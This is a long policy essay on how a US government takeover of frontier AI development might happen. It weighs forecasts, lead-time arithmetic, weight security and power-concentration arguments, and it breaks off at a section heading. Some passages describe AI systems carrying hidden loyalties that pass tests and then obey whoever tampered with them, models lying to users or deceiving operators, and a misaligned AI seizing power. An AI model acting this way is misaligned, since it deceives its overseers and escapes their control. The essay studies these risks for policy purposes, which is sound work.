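# Safety strategy for a world where frontier AI comes under state control

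## What state control would mean for people working on AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the few organisations able to build them. At the end of 2026, most of those organisations belong to American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work. Governments have an obvious interest in this technology. State control is any arrangement in which a government, not the developer, has the final say over how to build or use frontier AI. A takeover is the process, sudden or gradual, that brings about state control. (The danger that AI systems themselves seize power is called loss of control.) Nearly everything written about a takeover concerns the United States.

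People who work on AI safety try to keep frontier AI models from causing unintended harm and from helping people who intend harm. Much of the work is technical. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Others study a model's inner workings or test whether it would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Still others guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Test results help prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

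In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model, the long and expensive first stage, by at least six weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, with more than 100 others to follow, and that no safety incident had forced the delay. A researcher at Anthropic who wanted that delay had to persuade the company's leadership. Under state control, she would have to persuade an official, perhaps a military one, who might overrule her even if her company's leadership agreed with her. Officials would also decide who may read her findings, who may join her team, and which uses of the model the developer may refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already raised the question of which uses a developer may refuse.

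### Ownership, direction, consolidation and bans

Talk of "nationalizing AI" tends to run together four things that need not come together.

State ownership means that the government holds some or all of a developer's shares. It does not necessarily give the government power over the developer's decisions. For example, the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel under a 2025 deal and received about 9.9% of the common stock, but took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

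State direction means officials decide what a developer builds, when it stops or whom it serves, regardless of who owns it. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. The government used that power during the COVID-19 pandemic without having to buy the companies.

Consolidation means reducing several frontier developers to one project, and private companies could do this without any government taking part. OpenAI's charter contains a "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. If OpenAI kept that promise, two developers would in effect become one.

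A ban on outside work can exempt a chosen project or apply to everyone. The US ban on developing biological weapons is of the second kind. The country renounced its own offensive programme in 1969, and developing such weapons has been a crime under US law since 1990, so the ban does not protect a state project.

These differences matter a good deal to someone on a safety team. A passive government shareholding might not change her work at all. Government direction changes whose approval she needs to delay a release. Consolidation removes rival developers and some of the pressure to hurry, but also the more careful employer she might have moved to. A ban on other projects would prevent people who think the merged project reckless from leaving to start their own. A government project in the strict sense, a single AGI effort under direct government authority that merges or replaces private laboratories,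 requires only direction and consolidation. Confusion starts because many people assume it also includes state ownership and a ban.

### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the United States would probably stop well short of such a project. They expected "soft nationalization", in which the state leaves ownership of a private industry largely unchanged but uses a wide range of policies to gain control over its direction, impact and applications. It introduces these policies one after another as its security worries grow. They distinguished this from total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control.

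Cheng and Katzke sort the levers into thirteen sets, each running from mild to severe options. To limit development, the government might first require laboratories to report large training runs, then require approval before a run starts, then license developers, and in the extreme case forbid runs above a certain size. Oversight could begin with a feed of monitoring data and end with officials stationed permanently in the laboratory, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Other sets cover security clearances and travel for key researchers, the classification of research, the allocation of computing power, and government shareholdings, from a minority stake to a full buyout.

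In one of their scenarios, US intelligence learns in late 2029 that China is developing swarms of drones that fight without human intervention. Washington responds with a large military development partnership, clearances for key researchers, export controls on research, permits for advanced chips and government representatives on the boards of the leading laboratories. The government has not nationalized the laboratories in the traditional sense, but a safety researcher at one of them may now need a clearance and may be unable to discuss some of her results with colleagues abroad.

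They argue against total nationalization mostly because it would be expensive and difficult. The industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding when they wrote, laboratories at companies such as Google and Meta were entangled with the rest of the business, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. If the levers give the government the kinds of control it cares about, ownership would add little except a legal and political fight.

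This argument is persuasive for a moderately worried government but seems weaker for a frightened one. A President who believed that the next model would decide the balance of world power is unlikely to be put off by litigation or share prices. Cheng and Katzke allow for this by treating total nationalization as a last resort rather than ruling it out. Some of the proposal's first readers also objected to the word "nationalization". They complained that a reporting duty is ordinary regulation and a contract is ordinary procurement, and that the word would put off people who have no quarrel with either. The definition of state control helps here, because a developer that must report a training run still has the final say over it, while one that must get approval does not.

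### A forecast of government-led development

Cheng and Katzke deliberately gave no probabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to supply some in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, an account of a forecasting workshop that seems to date from the first half of 2025. The organisers asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States first develops an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, and to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government built and acquired it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and obtained the finished model to deploy as it saw fit.

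The three-hour online workshop used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi technique for getting estimates from experts. IDEA does not require the experts to reach a consensus. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part: six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Participants first gave private estimates with their reasons. They then read one another's responses under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, debated with the help of a facilitator, and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

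The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, that is, groups of past cases that share some feature with advanced AI. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious projects in science and engineering, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and only 23% of the past AI systems. So the answer depends heavily on which resemblance one trusts. Weighting all five equally gives 59%. The participants finished far below that, at 34% on average (28% for the forecasters, 40% for the policy specialists), and divided the 34% among five forms:

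| Form of the project | What the government does | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project | 14% |
| Private contractor | Signs a voluntary contract with one private laboratory | 9% |
| Government laboratory | Runs the project in its own laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | Moves a project midway from a private laboratory to its own | 4% |
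| Legal compulsion | Forces one private laboratory to build the system | 3% |

Only 8 of the 34 points fall on the two forms in which the work must finish in a single government laboratory. In most of the rest, a safety researcher could well keep the same employer and the same office while the US government took over the decisions. Four participants gave the consortium a high probability because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. Four doubted that a slow-moving government would have a plan ready if the system arrived within a few years. The group gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project if there were one. Several argued that national security would be the main reason to start one, but one participant pointed out that security agencies might shut out foreign nationals, on whom the leading laboratories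 depend.

These estimates are uncertain. The average 90% interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%. Only eleven people took part, and they answered before the events of 2026. Discussion hardly changed their estimates (initial ones predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9). The strict definition matters even more, because it excludes cases where the White House can halt a training run but the company keeps the finished model. It also excludes a government takeover of a model that already exists, which three participants thought the more likely course. The 34% therefore leaves out much of what Cheng and Katzke describe, and on the workshop's own assumptions the chance of state control in the broad sense must be higher.

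### Welcoming, resisting and shaping

People who want to act before a state takeover can take roughly three stances. They can welcome state control and help bring it about, because they think a government would handle frontier AI more safely than competing companies do. They can resist it and try to prevent or delay it, because they think the state would add worse dangers than it removed. Or they can shape it by working on the terms in advance, so that it does less harm and more good whatever form it takes.

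All three also have advocates outside the safety field. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing demands for central management as something every major technological revolution eventually produces. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that gradual nationalization has already begun through stakes, subsidies and procurement, and focuses on the conditions.

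### US policy at the end of 2026

The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, outside audits and security measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the companies keep the final say.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy (he had just ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter names the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office as vice chairs,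 according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a study of three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

Its most concrete idea so far is a legal duty on developers to report incidents. Clayton has already pressured one company without such a law. He recalls in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that after Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests, the government told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems. This is the mildest kind of pressure that Cheng and Katzke had in mind. In November the Justice Department added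 its own task force to combat the compromise or misuse of American AI by foreign actors and fraudsters.

Separate proposals would give the public part ownership of AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of each leading AI company giving the government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such stakes in six companies at about $800 billion, and list Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Gavin Newsom of California as backers of some version of such a fund. Asked whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might". Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 government deals for shares or warrants since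 his second term began. Anthropic has so far pledged 5% of its shares to its own public benefit fund, not to the state.

A 5% stake would give the government hardly any direct say over safety, but it might affect safety work indirectly. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability, which would matter to safety researchers whose last resort is the regulator. He would put any stake in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes.

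The newest proposals are for the government to direct AI companies. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for mandatory audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next, and government authority to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. If Congress granted Amodei's requests, the government would have the final say over the most important safety decisions without owning a share in the companies, which include Amodei's own. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, finds that as of early December there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's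 first appeal in September. A new Congress will take up the question. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November. Their majorities take their seats in January, a few weeks before Clayton's recommendations are due.

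## The argument for welcoming a government project

People who welcome state control on safety grounds usually want a single government project to replace the competing laboratories. Their argument has four premises.

1. Companies that compete with each other cut safety work to keep up.
2. One project would have more lead time than any single company has now, and could spend it on safety.
3. Only a state can stop other states from stealing model weights.
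4. Decisions of this size need a public mandate, and no company has one.

Lead time is how many months a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it could pause before that rival overtook it.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't fully justify a government project. A law requiring every company to slow down together would also address competition. The government might be able to help three companies protect their weights, and officials could have final authority over the three without merging them. So anyone who welcomes the project must also believe that these lighter measures would fail or come too late, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

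Some people want public ownership mainly for other reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats seizure without compensation as a question of whether the people or the oligarchs are sovereign.

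### Aschenbrenner and Altman

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the safety argument in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI systems far smarter than people, by about 2030, and thought that a lead of a few months in building it might decide a war. He predicted that the US government would step in in 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the researchers might still work outside government, more likely in a joint venture between laboratories, cloud-computing companies and the state, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian products,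 much as Boeing went on from bombers to airliners.

Much of Aschenbrenner's case concerns the chain of command. He argues that a company with superintelligence might be strong enough to overthrow the government, and that nobody would let a chief executive command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, but the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test (apparently a reference to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days). Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the Vice President knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

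Aschenbrenner also thinks regulation would not be enough. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of a model's alignment look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give researchers more confidence before the next training run. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone has to decide within days, and a regulator who spends years on evaluations and standards can't help. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

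Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation, and the political part has done badly so far. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the Defense Production Act had not been used for such a project, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force that followed in the autumn are still far from what Aschenbrenner described.

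Altman put the idea much more tentatively in early 2026. Answering questions on X while OpenAI renegotiated its terms with the Pentagon, he wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism, but added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) connects his answers to a belief that an elected government should outrank unelected companies. That is the premise about a public mandate, and Altman could hold it without thinking a government project would be technically safer. He was also defending a government contract, and the journalist Casey Newton doubted that he wanted the state to take over OpenAI soon. The remark is therefore weak evidence for the safety argument, although it does show that the head of a company that would have to give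 up control has considered the idea.

### Whether competition makes companies cut safety

The best evidence that competition limits how careful a company can be comes from Anthropic, which takes some pride in its caution but has come close to admitting this limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

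Other companies have not gone further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse part of the revision, but it also finds that safety frameworks across the industry "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

On the other hand, competition evidently hasn't made voluntary pauses impossible. Nine months after the newsletter Transformer covered Anthropic's change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But Anthropic can end such a delay whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to pause too.

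The most careful analysis of the question is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They accept that merging the laboratories would reduce racing between them, though perhaps by less than expected, because teams inside a single project can race too. They also note that competition sometimes improves safety. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A government could also regulate the racing without merging the laboratories.

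When the same analysis appeared on the LessWrong forum, a commenter objected that more projects would be dangerous even if none of them raced. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, with each extra project adding another draw. The commenter thinks that attack is easier than defence, so that one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, and that people should therefore draw as few balls as possible. For example, if each draw independently carried a 5% risk of producing a misaligned system, five draws would carry a risk of about 23% of producing at least one.

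The risks at different laboratories are unlikely to be independent, though. The large laboratories train their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one company's methods would probably appear at the others, and closing four out of five would then remove less risk than the calculation implies. A merged project would also face the risk again with each new model.

Davidson replied that one good laboratory might make the others safer by finding and sharing a way to align advanced models, or by producing convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power. He thought such evidence would be meaningfully less likely to appear if only one of the top five laboratories, chosen at random, remained open. The commenter agreed that a shared solution to alignment would matter a lot, giving it a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if it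 happened. But he or she doubted that a company would give something so valuable to its competitors.

Davidson and the commenter returned to the subject after several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users. The commenter had become more pessimistic, because customers complained but kept using the models. Davidson agreed, and he had also become more worried about racing. But he didn't expect a government-led project to do much better by default. He thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems to me the most that the evidence on competition can support. There may well be too many frontier developers, but it doesn't follow that there should be only one.

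### How much lead time a merger would buy

A merged project would no longer have to worry about an American competitor a few weeks behind it. It could also pool all the laboratories' chips, speed up now to increase its lead over China, and then use the extra months to slow down when models become dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how much time for safety work a merger could gain. Suppose the second and third US laboratories are one and two months behind the first, a foreign rival is six months behind it, and all four work at the same speed. If the leading laboratory pauses to fix a safety problem, an American competitor catches up after one month. If the three US laboratories merge, their nearest rival is the foreign one, so the merged project can pause for six months before losing its lead, even though nobody's research has sped up.

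But this assumes that the merger causes no delay and that the rival doesn't react. The table varies both assumptions, still with invented numbers. A "month of work" means what a laboratory gets done in a month at the original speed.

| After the merger | Calculation | Months the project can pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | The rival is 6 months of work behind | 6 |
| Reorganisation stops the project's work for four months | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
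| The rival starts a crash programme and works 1.5 times as fast; the project pauses six months later | The gap shrinks to 6 − (0.5 × 6) = 3 months of work, which the rival covers in 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 | 2 |
| Pooled chips let the project work 1.5 times as fast, and the rival matches it | The gap stays at 6 months of work, which the rival covers in 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 | 4 |
| Reorganisation takes four months and the rival works 1.5 times as fast | The rival does 1.5 × 4 = 6 months of work before the project restarts | 0 |

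A four-month delay takes away four of the five months of lead that the merger added, and so does a crash programme by the rival. If both happen, the whole lead is gone and the project is worse off than three separate laboratories, which could at least pause for a month. Even if both sides speed up equally, the project's lead still shrinks, because a faster rival closes the same gap in fewer months.

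Both setbacks are plausible. Researchers would have to move, wait for security clearances and agree on whose code to use. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy, and recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. Commenters on the Forethought analysis disagreed about whether centralisation slows research in general. One cited the Manhattan Project as a success, and another replied that the project replaced nothing, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb beforehand. By contrast, the merger would interrupt several well-funded frontier AI efforts that are already making fast progress.

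Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger of US laboratories to persuade China that AGI matters more than anything else. They add that China might try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A commenter pointed out that China's reaction might depend on the reason for the merger, because a project whose declared purpose is to make AI safe is less threatening than one meant to beat China. Hadshar agreed, but thought a project meant to beat China was far more likely.

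The purpose also affects whether the project would use its lead for safety at all. A President who has just merged the country's AI companies to win a race will find it awkward to announce a pause, even with a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner wants the project both to beat the authoritarian powers and to use some of its lead for safety, but he offers no rule for what to do when these aims conflict. One project is still easier to stop than several, because fewer people need convincing, as Hadshar also accepted. Consolidation therefore makes a pause easier if the people in charge take the danger seriously, but if they don't, they will probably use the extra months to build more capable models.

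The comparison so far has also been a little unfair to the separate laboratories, because it assumes that they can't stop together. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would take up two or three of the six months in the example. If it applied to all three laboratories, none could overtake another during the wait, and no one would be delayed by a merger. The commenter with the urn argued that rules this strict amount to centralisation. Davidson preferred to keep that word for a single project that does all the pre-training. The distinction seems worth keeping, because such rules would let the state direct the laboratories without merging them. The rules would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, who thinks decisions will have to change from week to week. But an official with the power to halt training at any of the three laboratories could act about as quickly as the director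 of a single project. The main doubt is whether Congress will give anyone that power in time.

### Who can protect the weights

The whole lead disappears if the rival copies the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explains why someone would steal one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also escape any restrictions and monitoring the developer had imposed. Aschenbrenner concludes that a private laboratory's safety precautions won't matter, because everyone will depend on the precautions of whoever stole its model.

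RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker that a system can probably keep out. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers. SL5 should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the very best of those hackers.

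*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which leaves them vulnerable to a determined state. It lists some security lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, unauthorised users got in through a contractor. A few weeks earlier, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. The lapses at Anthropic show that a company guarding one of the world's most capable models can make elementary mistakes, but they don't establish CCP penetration, since none is known to have involved a foreign state copying weights.

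The case for state help is strong. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and physical protection for data centres. A company can do some of this, but it has no intelligence service to warn it about a particular spy and can't defend a building against a foreign military.

It is less obvious that the state could protect only one project. The commenter with the urn made a simple calculation with admittedly invented numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of breaking into one merged project. If it instead divides its effort among three separate laboratories, and so has only a 33% chance at each, it has a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. Three laboratories would be as safe as the merged project only if the chance at each fell to about 21%.

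Hadshar replied that security only needs to be good enough for the danger, even if one project would be somewhat better protected than three. She expected the government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, for two to five projects. She also doubted that a merged project would be small. Three laboratories with 100 employees each might become a national effort with 1,000, all of them possible targets for a spy. A rival that sees the United States put everything into one project also has more reason to go after it. She and Davidson think that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also more tempting, and can't say which effect would be larger. They are more hopeful that it would keep out weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, which might lack the skill.

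Since they wrote, most practical work has aimed to help several developers at once. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and national security who are preparing a common standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out a design for buildings where trained models could run at SL5, with hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. Although no laboratory has publicly reached SL5, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* saw no sign that the government would force companies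 to improve, none of these plans requires the companies to merge.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI, may be harder to protect than model weights. Weights fill terabytes, so a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. A later RAND report looks at algorithmic insights, which are spread across code, documents and conversations. A researcher can also carry an important one out of the building in her head. Governments have long experience of vetting people and limiting what each person is told, so the argument for state involvement is arguably stronger here than for weights. Merging the laboratories might still make things worse, because a spy who would now learn only one company's methods could then learn everyone's.

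### If a government project is coming anyway

Aschenbrenner has another argument for welcoming the project, which does not depend on any of the four premises. If the government will take over in any case, he thinks it should start early, because by the last moment the weights would already have been stolen. A couple of extra years would also give officials time to learn the subject, improve security and get a merged laboratory working before they have to make the most dangerous decisions.

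Davidson and Hadshar agree that if a single project were certain, starting it early would be better than starting it late, but they don't think it is certain. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, yet two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it. Antitrust law also makes a monopoly less likely. A government that fears one company will pull far ahead can require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and a government worried about national security can rely on contracts and partnerships. The forecasting workshop's estimate of 34% also supports their view, even allowing for its strict definition.

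Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that consolidation would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. Their guess depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still want a single project, provided the project would use its lead to slow down.

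## The argument for resisting a government project

Davidson and Hadshar argue against a single project mainly because of the risk of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a state or society that others can no longer check. People who oppose a government project on safety grounds usually put this danger first. They also expect that secrecy would shut out independent researchers and critics, that nobody would be in a position to catch a lone project's mistakes, and that an openly national effort would alarm rival states. They can believe all this while distrusting the AI companies and fearing AI as much as Aschenbrenner does, and their main argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

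### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Even a dictator depends on other people. Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. He needs soldiers who will obey illegal orders, officials who will keep paying them, and engineers who will keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, he fails. Courts and legislatures also depend on cooperation, because a judge has no troops and a ruling takes effect only when officials comply.

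*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a later Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could end this dependence. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, and the new systems would refuse an illegal order only if someone had built them to.

The people who develop the AI could instead train a hidden loyalty into it. The system would behave normally in tests, the army would install it in its drones, and at the decisive moment it would obey whoever had tampered with it. If the developers use each generation of models to build the next, the loyalty could spread to every later system.

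A small group could also keep the best models for itself, giving it superhuman help with weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion while its opponents had nothing comparable. A coup normally takes many conspirators, any of whom may expose it, but copies of a model could do much of the planning instead. This could become possible before AI can replace an army, which would take huge numbers of robots as well as software.

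In an earlier note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar explain why a single project would make all this easier. Competing developers have the expertise to spot a hidden loyalty in each other's systems and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, which gives the rest of society access to AI nearly as powerful as the developers' own, whereas a monopoly could hold its best model back. Because the President's attention is limited, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of five projects would. The project would gain the state's other resources, and the state and the project would become less independent of each other.

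Even if a project concentrated power, much more would have to happen before democracy was lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains that those means depend on people whom AI could replace. But this applies only once AI has replaced many of them. In a project's first year, the army would still consist of human soldiers and the courts would still have human marshals. The argument for resisting a project is therefore much stronger against one that keeps its monopoly for a decade than against one that Congress could dissolve after two years, assuming the project would actually dissolve.

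People who worry mainly about losing control of AI also have a reason to care about coups. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with a great deal of authority and get rid of the people who might have monitored it. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, it is then well placed to take power itself.

### Whether companies would be any safer

An obvious reply is that private companies concentrate power too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies in control of the models that countless applications depend on, and expects similar results whether power concentrates in companies or states. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each set out to save AI from unrestrained corporate development, and that market incentives then captured both companies. The mechanism doesn't require public office either, since the head of a private laboratory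 could plant a hidden loyalty in a system the laboratory sells to the army.

The head of a company would, however, have to deceive the army, and his competitors would have the skill to catch him. A government project puts the AI's developers and the troops' commanders under the same authority from the start, and removes the competitors. This difference matters as long as there are several frontier developers of roughly equal strength. If one company pulls far ahead, most of the difference disappears, and anyone who resists a government project on these grounds should be nearly as worried about that company.

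Defenders of the project also reply that elected governments have checks that companies lack. Voters can remove a President but not Altman, and Congress can summon officials and cut off their money. This is the best reply available, and today it is largely correct. Its weakness is that the project might erode the very checks it relies on. Companies in competition restrain each other because they want to survive, whereas the rules that restrain a monopoly are, in Forethought's analysis, a matter of policy and so easier to reverse. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would concretely stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough, though they allow that someone may find one. (A later section takes up the candidates.)

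The two sides partly disagree about timing. The defenders describe American institutions as they work now, and the opponents describe what might be left of them after several years of a government monopoly on the most capable AI. Even someone who accepts both descriptions faces a hard choice. Davidson and Hadshar ask whether to prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China to AGI but also more likely to slide into dictatorship, and they don't claim to have an answer.

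### What secrecy would hide

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to the Axios article in Ya Libnan, experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that an emergency review group soon began work. An intelligence agency that made the same discovery would have an obvious reason to keep it secret, so under a government project, the people who maintain the world's encryption might never have heard of it.

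The same article cites a report from late November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest models are now too dangerous to release, and that some would stop training new ones altogether. Amodei has since confirmed part of this. Employees who talk to a journalist about such things may lose their jobs. If the information were classified, they could go to prison, and Congress and the public would be less likely to learn that the staff were frightened.

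Secrecy would also slow alignment research, much of which depends on outsiders who try to reproduce results and find that some don't hold. A monopoly would have no competitive reason to publish, and researchers without a clearance couldn't examine its models even if they suspected a flaw.

The best answer is that a government can choose how much to hide. It could classify the weights and training methods but publish the results of safety tests, or give clearances to outside reviewers. Companies also keep many secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which favours designing a government project well, assumes that one exists and warns that an insufficiently cautious or secure version might damage national security more than the status quo.

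Much of the case for a government project is a case for secrecy. A security officer who worries about stolen insights will want fewer people to know them and will be wary of publishing anything related to them, including safety results, which often reveal how developers trained a model. Bad results would also embarrass the officials who decide what to classify.

### One set of mistakes

In the previous section's urn argument, each extra developer is another chance to build a misaligned system, but an extra developer is also another chance to notice a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a popular training method has a hidden flaw and that any competent team has a 60% chance of finding it in time. One team would miss it 40% of the time, while three independent teams would all miss it only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time.

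As with the urn, though, laboratories that use similar methods will tend to overlook the same things, so three laboratories aren't three independent checks. Checkers also don't have to build models themselves, so a government project could pay several teams to attack its models and get some of the benefit without the extra draws from the urn. But those teams would need models and equipment about as good as the project's own, and it would be awkward for them to depend on the project for their pay.

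A monopoly also leaves its customer with no alternative. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government with only one capable AI supplier has no leverage over it. Owning the supplier would help the government control the price, but it wouldn't help if the product were defective. If tests suggested that the project's best model was deceiving its operators, the Pentagon would have to use it anyway or fall back on a much weaker one. With three developers, it could at least check whether another company's model showed the same signs and, if not, buy that one in the meantime.

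### Alarm in Beijing

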